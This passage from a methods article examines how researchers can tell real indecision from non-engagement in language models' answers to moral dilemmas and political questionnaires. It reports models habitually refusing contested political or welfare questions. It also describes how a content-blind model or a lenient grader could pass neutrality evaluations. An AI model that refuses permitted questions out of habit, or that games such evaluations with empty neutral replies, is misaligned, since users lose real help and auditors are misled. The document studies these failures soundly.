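Researchers should therefore record whether each draw contained any reasoning, so that they can compare draws with and without it for the same dilemma and option order. The prompt is identical across these draws, so if those with reasoning lean one way and the others split or repeat a letter, reasoning is a plausible cause of the difference.

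### Biases that reasoning leaves in place

Huang found that some large biases shrank when models reasoned at length. The difference between the approve and oppose forms moved toward zero by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5.

Some biases remained when the models reasoned. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's bias toward the second position fell from 0.13 to 0.02, but its bias toward a particular answer word showed no reliable change. GPT-5.4 mini's overall bias was 0.01 without reasoning, 0.19 at a low reasoning setting and 0.11 at a high one. Luna, the OpenAI model that favoured the affirmative answer, did so less as the effort setting rose, with the bias falling from 0.42 to 0.22. Luna's simpler contrast between approve and oppose stayed near −0.08 throughout, so that measure alone would not have shown the improvement.

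Swapping the options is therefore still necessary when a model reasons. An argument written before the letter doesn't guarantee that the argument determined it.

### Revealing a stance or creating one

Suppose a model keeps answering B when it doesn't reason, but chooses mercy in 90% of draws when it does. It may have leaned toward mercy all along, and a bias toward the letter B hid this. Or it may have had no leaning until it wrote out the arguments, and those for mercy happened to be easier to write.

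To settle this, the researcher also needs an estimate of the model's stance taken without reasoning and without a choice between two letters. Huang gets one by having the model rate each course of action separately. When Opus 5 went from no reasoning to maximum reasoning, the stances estimated from these ratings differed by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its yes/no answers became much more consistent. Reasoning seems to have brought the answers into line with the stance already present in its ratings.

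That is good evidence for revelation in one model. It may not extend to new questions, because Huang's dilemmas are well known and the model may have seen them in training, along with common verdicts. It is also weak evidence about DeepSeek's model, for which there is no comparable reading without reasoning. That model's index of 0.63 could reflect leanings that the constrained client had hidden, leanings that formed as it reasoned, or both.

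The same comparison would work for the leave request. The model would first rate approval and refusal separately, without reasoning. Later, it would reason and then choose between them, once in each option order.

- If approval got the higher rating and the reasoned choices favour approval, reasoning probably revealed the leaning.
- If the ratings were equal and the reasoned choices consistently favour approval, reasoning probably supplied at least part of it.
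- If different draws reason their way to different options, the model remains undecided, however confident each answer sounds.

A leaning that forms during reasoning can be real, since people also make up their minds by thinking. It predicts what the model will do when it reasons, but the model may not act on it when reasoning is turned off.

### Declining as a third outcome

Opus 4.8 refused to choose on 74 of 720 draws (10.3%) through the raw interface. It replied that a single letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation, or that the decision was not its to make. The other three Anthropic models never refused, and neither did Opus 4.8 through the subscription client.

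In a separate run, Opus refused 85 times out of 720 without a system prompt and never with the added agent prompt. Its willingness to choose therefore depended on instructions that had nothing to do with the dilemmas. A researcher who used only the client would have recorded 720 choices and no refusals.

The method of counting refusals has a large effect on the result. Suppose a model receives the leave request 40 times, choosing fairness 27 times, choosing mercy three times and declining ten times.

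| Method | P(v1) for fairness |
|---|---|
| Leave refusals out | 27/30 = 0.90 |
| Give each option half a vote per refusal | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| Lowest possible, if every refusal hid a choice of mercy | 27/40 = 0.68 |
| Highest possible, if every refusal hid a choice of fairness | 37/40 = 0.93 |

Leaving refusals out can make a hesitant model look firm. It is safer to report all three shares (67.5% fairness, 7.5% mercy and 25% declined) and to break them down by option order, because if the model declines more often in one order, the remaining draws are no longer counterbalanced.

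A program that extracts answers can also record a letter when the model has refused to choose. Won and colleagues' first program made Haiku look locked in this way on one dilemma, where 26 of its 39 replies were refusals or hedges. A refusal that mentions "A or B" names A first in both option orders, so a program that takes the first letter it finds records A before and after the swap, which is the pattern of a lock. A different fault in reading the replies gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an index of 0.11. When Won and colleagues collected the answers again, the index was 0.80. They could find these errors only because they had kept the full text of every reply.

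Refusal rates vary with the question format as well as the model. In Hung's comparison of five formats, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the time and gave a usable answer 63.3% of the time. No other model refused more than 1.3% of the time. Across models, the format that asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes had the worst results, with 8.6% refusals and 71.9% usable answers. A format that described downsides in words got 92.3% usable answers.

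Some of the "usable" exchange rates were hardly answers. Claude gave exactly zero on every item that Hung could score, and Gemini did so on 96% of them. Hung's program accepted zeros, but a zero could be a sincere statement that one outcome is worth none of the other, a polite way of declining to trade, or a habit that ignores the items, like a letter lock.

### Offering a tie

The simplest way to find ties would be to let the model report them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 models. They first asked the models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then gave them 3,000 dilemmas in which such values conflict. In one version the models had to pick a side, while in the other they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

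When models could give neutral answers, these made up between 48.2% and 100% of responses in the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, while Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "Depends". Versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers on nearly all of the dilemmas.

Of the two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" means indifference, while "Depends" may be a request for more detail. That request is reasonable when the question is whether truthfulness matters more than privacy and no circumstances are given. Neither answer clearly expresses ambivalence or incommensurability. To separate those conditions, a researcher would need to offer answers that describe them, such as "both sides have strong claims and I can't rank them".

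Mahajan and colleagues then tested whether the remaining choices were more informative. They ranked the 16 values by each model's abstract choices and compared that ranking with one based on its forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model also had to pick a value in every abstract comparison. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer those comparisons neutrally and the researchers excluded the neutral answers.

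The improvement suggests that neutral answers tend to mark comparisons where a forced choice reveals little about the model's priorities. If models had given neutral answers at random, leaving them out would only have reduced the amount of data. The result fits the idea that forced choices hide ties, but it fits equally well with a response bias that decides close comparisons, because a neutral option would let the model avoid those too.

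When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlations fell to around zero or below for many models. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to how few choices were left. A tie option can therefore remove so much weak evidence that too little remains to rank anything.

Other studies found models much less willing to be neutral. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested models on contested social issues and found that they rarely claimed neutrality and often gave incoherent answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) had models allocate donor kidneys and found that, unlike people, they rarely expressed indecision. The studies differ so much in subject and format that there is no general rate at which models call ties.

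### A tie option needs its own swap

A model may choose an option labelled "C: equal" only because of its letter or position. If the tie is always C and always last, a model biased toward C or toward the last option will look neutral, and swapping A and B won't reveal the bias. Researchers also have to vary the tie's letter and position. A model that is really reporting ties should keep choosing the tie wherever it appears.

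Rating scales have the same weakness. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), researchers gave models a moral questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6, once with 1 as the low end and once with 1 as the high end. They then subtracted the reversed answers from 7 and averaged the two runs.

A model that always answered 2 would score 2 in the first run and 7 − 2 = 5 in the second. The average is 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, so the model would look moderate. Order averaging produces the same false neutrality with two letters. The researchers avoid it by averaging only for models that pass attention checks under both versions of the scale.

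A five-point scale with a neutral midpoint is harder to check. Reversing it turns 1 into 5 and 2 into 4, but 3 stays 3. A model that always answers 3 will therefore give consistent ratings in both directions, whether or not it has compared the options. Control items can help, because a model that answers 3 for two identical options should move away from 3 when one option is plainly worse.

### Answers in the model's own words

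Huang instead removed the letters, showing models a dilemma and its two courses of action and having them state a decision in free text. Two judge models from different companies then classified each reply as favouring the first course, the second or neither.

Both judges found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and they never assigned opposite sides to the 22,471 that both considered committed. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed. Decisions therefore seem easy to read from free text, but a human needs to check which replies are ties.

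In the typical configuration, the stances models took in free text also correlated strongly across dilemmas with other measurements: 0.87 with separate ratings and 0.87 with yes/no answers, averaged to cancel response bias. This counts against the idea that these models gave inconsistent yes/no answers because they had nothing to express.

A high commitment rate does not rule out indecision. The prompt asked for a decision and did not mention a tie. A respondent that alternated between two firm perspectives would commit in every reply and still favour each side equally often over many replies. To detect that, a researcher has to check how often repeated replies to the same dilemma favour the same side. The overall correlation can be high even if replies to a few close dilemmas are split.

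Free text may also change more than the answer format, because a model that writes several sentences can weigh the options as it writes, even with its separate reasoning setting turned off. If Opus 4.8 chose clearly in free text on the dilemmas where it had repeated B, the cause could be removing the answer letters or giving it more room to reason. Comparing a prompt that asks for the decision first with one that asks for the reasons first would help separate these causes.

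### When neutrality is a habit

A stated tie may not reflect indecision, even though it seems to be the most direct evidence of it, because the model may have learned to give neutral answers to certain kinds of question. Developers train models on examples of good replies and on ratings, and raters could approve of a cautious reply to a political question whether or not the model favors one side in its other answers.

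Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, found a pattern that suggests such training. They asked models to take a position on 107 contested issues in American public life, wording each issue six ways and asking each version 15 times. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 30% of the time on each of 19 issues, including gun control (83.3%) and reparations for slavery (74.4%). Other models refused 0.2% of the time on average.

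When the researchers added arguments to the prompt, Opus 4 stopped refusing, even when the arguments were evenly balanced. A conflict of values is therefore an unlikely explanation for the refusals, because by Alvarez and Brehm's logic, balanced arguments should leave an ambivalent respondent at least as torn as before. Lack of information is also unlikely, since the model's training data covered a large part of the internet and certainly included the main arguments about gun control.

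Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4 to avoid questions about its political views. When the prompt includes arguments, the question may look more like a request to assess a set of documents, so the model no longer avoids it. They had no access to the training, so this is a hypothesis, but it explains the sudden change when arguments are added better than indecision does.

Neutrality can also depend on the model's role. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models questions on which people disagree. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly and could reply "debatable" or something similar. They declared far fewer ties when they compared two short arguments for opposite sides. The researchers conclude that training for balanced answers may create only "a facade of neutrality".

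This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The judging prompt asked about qualities such as accuracy and depth, so a model could prefer one argument because it was better written and still have no view on the issue. When the researchers replaced the arguments with one-word positions in a check with GPT-4o, the judgments became extremely neutral. Both positions got very low scores because there was almost nothing to assess, so a tie can mean that the model found both sides equally lacking in content.

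A habitual refusal does not fit neatly under either indecision or non-engagement. The refusal depends on the topic, so the model is responding to the text. But it may not depend on how the options differ, and a researcher can call it a tie only if it does.

*Randomness, Not Representation* reports that GPT-4o uniformly answered "No preference" when asked to choose between lives in different countries. The model may have been following a rule against ranking lives rather than treating them as equal. To test that, a researcher could keep the country the same and ask the model whether to save one person or ten. A model that treats all lives as equal should choose the ten, while one that follows the rule would probably still answer "No preference".

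## What each misreading costs

When a model's answers split evenly, a researcher who mistakes non-engagement for indecision will conclude that the model is neutral when it may not be. The opposite mistake discards evidence that two values conflict. Reducing the risk of one error usually raises the risk of the other, so the right test depends on how someone will use the result.

### A centrist score without centrist answers

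The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to +10. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and worked out the scoring formula from the results. They could then calculate how a model would score if it ignored the propositions.

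A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which is well into authoritarian territory. Agreement counts as left-wing on nine of the 18 economic propositions and as right-wing on the other nine, so a constant answer cancels out. The 43 social propositions divide 12 to 31, so there it doesn't. (One proposition affects neither score.)

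The researchers remove this artefact by averaging over four versions of each question, which reverse the order of the answers, the answer keys, both or neither. The same model then scores at the exact centre. An auditor would wrongly report an authoritarian model after using one version, or a centrist model after averaging all four.

Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, comes close to this case. It stayed near the centre even when the researchers told it to answer as, for example, an authoritarian right-winger. They measured the share of its most probable answers that pointed in the expected direction, which is exactly 0.50 for any respondent that ignores the content of the propositions. The model scored about 0.50 on both axes in all six conditions. It chose one of the two "strongly" options on 76 to 82% of propositions, so its central position came from strong answers that cancelled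 out.

When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, it chose a "strongly" option on only about a quarter of propositions, but 64% of its economic answers and 71% of its social ones still pointed toward the libertarian left. Its answers were mild but leaned consistently in one direction, and the final coordinates alone would not distinguish them from noise.

The error causes problems when someone questions the model another way. DeepSeek's model looked neutral in its original client but chose much more firmly once it could reason. Qwen 3 models scored on average 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian when they reasoned in writing before choosing than when they chose directly, although only 12 prompt configurations per model matched across the two formats. An auditor who used only the more neutral-looking format could approve a model for work in which it takes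 sides.

### Would a content-blind model pass?

OpenAI and Anthropic test political even-handedness with open-ended prompts, so a model cannot score as neutral by always choosing the same answer letter. The nearest equivalent in free text would be answering every political request with the same paragraph about how the issue is complex and thoughtful people disagree.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political angles. Another model grades each reply for five kinds of bias. The all-purpose paragraph would probably do well on four, because it offers no opinion, favours neither side, and neither dismisses nor inflames the user's view. The fifth is refusing to engage without a good reason, and the paragraph would be marked down for that only if the grader treated an empty reply as a refusal.

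Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of replies by choosing whether A is better, B is better, or (option C) the two are similarly helpful. Anthropic's documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, defines a pair as even-handed if the grader gives option C a probability above one half. A model that ignored the content of the requests and answered both with the same empty paragraph could get a near-perfect score, because the two replies would be equally helpful.

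A model that never engages should fail Anthropic's separate measure of refusals, so readers need both the refusal rate and the even-handedness score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and refused 5% of the time. The highest refusal rate in the comparison was 9%, for Llama 4, so blanket non-engagement is unlikely to explain the high scores.

Graders can also miss an empty reply. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5, acting as the grader, sometimes passed a pair of replies even though one merely acknowledged that the issue was complex. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Because the answer letters are fixed, a grader biased toward C would also make every model look more even-handed. The scores ranged from 66% to 97%, so Claude was not always answering C, but rotating the letters would reveal a weaker bias.

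A reader discussing *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an online post that repeated a Washington Post test, pointed out that a model could pass both companies' tests and still take sides in a forced choice. The post also shows how much the format affects the results. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in about 80% of its answers under the newspaper's instructions, which included a 30-word limit. The share fell to 34% without the instructions, and to 15.8% when the author also removed questions about fringe positions.

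OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies may ask vendors for the methods and results of their bias evaluations. The memorandum gives prompt pairs as an example but sets no required test or pass mark. A model that ignored all content would fail the truthfulness requirement on factual questions. But a model that answered factual questions well and chose the same answer letter for every value question could appear both truthful and neutral. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

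Mistakes could also be expensive for vendors. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, proposed a new contract clause. A contractor that failed to correct a violation of the principles after written notice could lose the contract and owe the cost of removing the model, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected that a draft would let the government apply its own benchmarks to an undefined standard. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that GSA issued its contract language before formal rulemaking, and Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 October. If an agency gave a model the political compass test with the answer options in a single order, a habit of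 choosing the first option could be mistaken for authoritarian bias.

### What happens when researchers drop the locked items

The opposite error often begins when a researcher takes the sensible precaution of excluding dilemmas on which a model gave the same letter in both orders. The researcher treats those as failed measurements and calculates the concentration index on the rest. Won and colleagues recommend reporting this score where such locks are common, but only alongside the overall index, and they call it "a conditional quantity".

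It is conditional because the filter and the score use the same answers. Locked dilemmas have low scores by construction, so dropping them also removes any low scores caused by real indecision.

In an invented example, a model chooses firmly on 50 of 100 dilemmas, scoring 0.90 on each, and is balanced on the other 50, choosing either option with equal probability. With 20 draws in each order, its index over all 100 dilemmas is about 0.51. About 17 of the balanced dilemmas will look locked by chance, and dropping them raises the index to 0.60. Dropping every balanced dilemma would raise it to 0.90, even though the model hasn't changed and is still undecided on half of the dilemmas.

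Filtering can also reverse a comparison between models. Over all 18 of Won and colleagues' dilemmas, Haiku scored 0.77 and Sonnet 0.48. Removing each model's locked dilemmas leaves Sonnet with 0.87 on nine dilemmas and Haiku with 0.82 on 17. Sonnet may look more decided only because the filter removed its hard cases. Comparing the models on dilemmas where neither was locked would be fairer, though the result would still apply only to those dilemmas.

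### Conflicts that disappear from welfare research

Discarded answers matter especially in research on AI welfare, which asks what, if anything, is good or bad for a model. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) adapted a 42-item questionnaire on human wellbeing and had models rate statements about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). They leave open whether models have welfare and ask how to measure it if models do.

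Most of the commercial models refused up to 80 to 100% of the time. The researchers attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional or introspective terms. A refusal learned in training is little evidence of whether a model has the states in question. The researchers kept four models, three from Anthropic and one based on Llama, so their results describe only models that would answer. Hung's comparison of question formats similarly lost three of its eight models to missing scores.

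The rules for cleaning the data could also remove signs of indecision. The program recorded no score if a reply contained two different ratings, such as "I think 2, but maybe I'm going with 5". The researchers excluded a whole questionnaire if more than eight answers were unusable. Both rules make sense for calculating a total score, but a reply that wavers between agreeing and disagreeing may be the best evidence of ambivalence in the data, and a questionnaire full of such replies would be excluded.

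Tagliabue and Dung kept the text of the replies, so other researchers can still look for conflicts in it. If a study stored only the ratings, discarding an answer might remove the only record of a conflict. Tagliabue and Dung also consider their measures more likely to miss a welfare state than to indicate one that isn't there, and discarding hesitant answers adds to the risk of missing one.

### How many flagged items does the model really ignore?

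The size of the filtering problem depends on how many of the discarded items were balanced. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model splits evenly on 100 dilemmas. On 30 of them it ignores the options and gives the same letter on about 73% of draws. On the other 70 it is balanced and chooses each option with equal probability. A researcher draws 20 answers with the options in each order and flags every dilemma for which the same letter gets a majority in both orders.

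This test flags 95% of the unread dilemmas and, because of the chance floor, 34% of the balanced ones:

- unread and flagged: 0.95 × 30 = 28.5
- balanced and flagged: 0.34 × 70 = 23.8
- share of flagged dilemmas that are unread: 28.5 / 52.3 = 54%

A researcher who discarded all 52 flagged dilemmas would lose a third of the balanced ones. If only ten of the 100 dilemmas were unread, just 24% of the flagged ones would be unread, so a flag is weaker evidence of non-engagement when non-engagement is rare.

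Counting the letters across all 40 draws allows a stricter test. The table applies two such rules to the original 30 and 70.

| Rule for flagging a dilemma | Unread and flagged | Balanced and flagged | Share of flagged that are unread | Unread but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same majority letter in both orders | 28.5 | 23.8 | 54% | 1.5 |
| Same letter in at least 27 of 40 draws | 25.0 | 2.7 | 90% | 5.0 |
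| Same letter in at least 30 of 40 draws | 14.1 | 0.2 | 99% | 15.9 |

With the strictest rule, a flag is almost always right, but the test misses more than half of the unread dilemmas because the model's pull toward one letter is fairly weak in this example. If the model gave the same letter on 95% of draws, as DeepSeek's model did, all three rules would catch nearly every unread dilemma. When the pull is weaker, more draws would help.

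The calculation also assumes that a balanced model picks letters at random. If the model instead breaks every tie by choosing B, counting letters won't help, so the researcher has to change the options.

### Which error matters more

In an audit of neutrality, failing to detect non-engagement is usually the worse error, because people may then rely on the model for questions where it takes sides. Wrongly flagging non-engagement mainly leads to extra testing. The majority-letter rule is therefore acceptable as a first screen, as long as the auditor retests with changed options and another question format before reporting anything about the model's values.

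Wrongly discarding a balanced item does more damage in welfare research or in a study of which values conflict. A strict rule suits these uses better, and researchers should label the flagged items and keep them in the data.

When a model grades work or screens applications, the distinction between indecision and non-engagement matters less. If it answers B in both orders, the candidate labeled B wins, whether the model found the two equal or ignored them both. The operator needs to run both orders and send conflicting results to a person.

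### What a report should state

Readers can check a result only if they can apply a different filter to it. For that they need the number of A's, B's and unusable replies in each option order, item by item. These counts are enough to calculate the choice rate, the letter pull and the number of locked items under any of the rules above. A report should also state:

- how the researchers read replies, and whether another rule changes the result (Haiku's index rose from 0.73 to 0.77 under Won and colleagues' stricter rule);
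- which items they dropped, whether they set the rule in advance, and the index both with and without those items;
- the exact model version, the date, the language and the access configuration (translating the 18 dilemmas into English moved choice rates by about 0.20 on average);
- the results of any control items or changed options.

The full text of the replies should be available too. Won and colleagues published the replies from every model except Grok-3, whose provider's terms did not allow it, so outsiders cannot recheck how the program read that model's answers.

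In a small side test in their own paper, they had Opus choose between options that were purely a matter of taste, such as names for a café. Opus's index was low, at 0.03, but they had no letter-lock reading for that test, so they could not tell whether Opus was indifferent or had repeated a letter.
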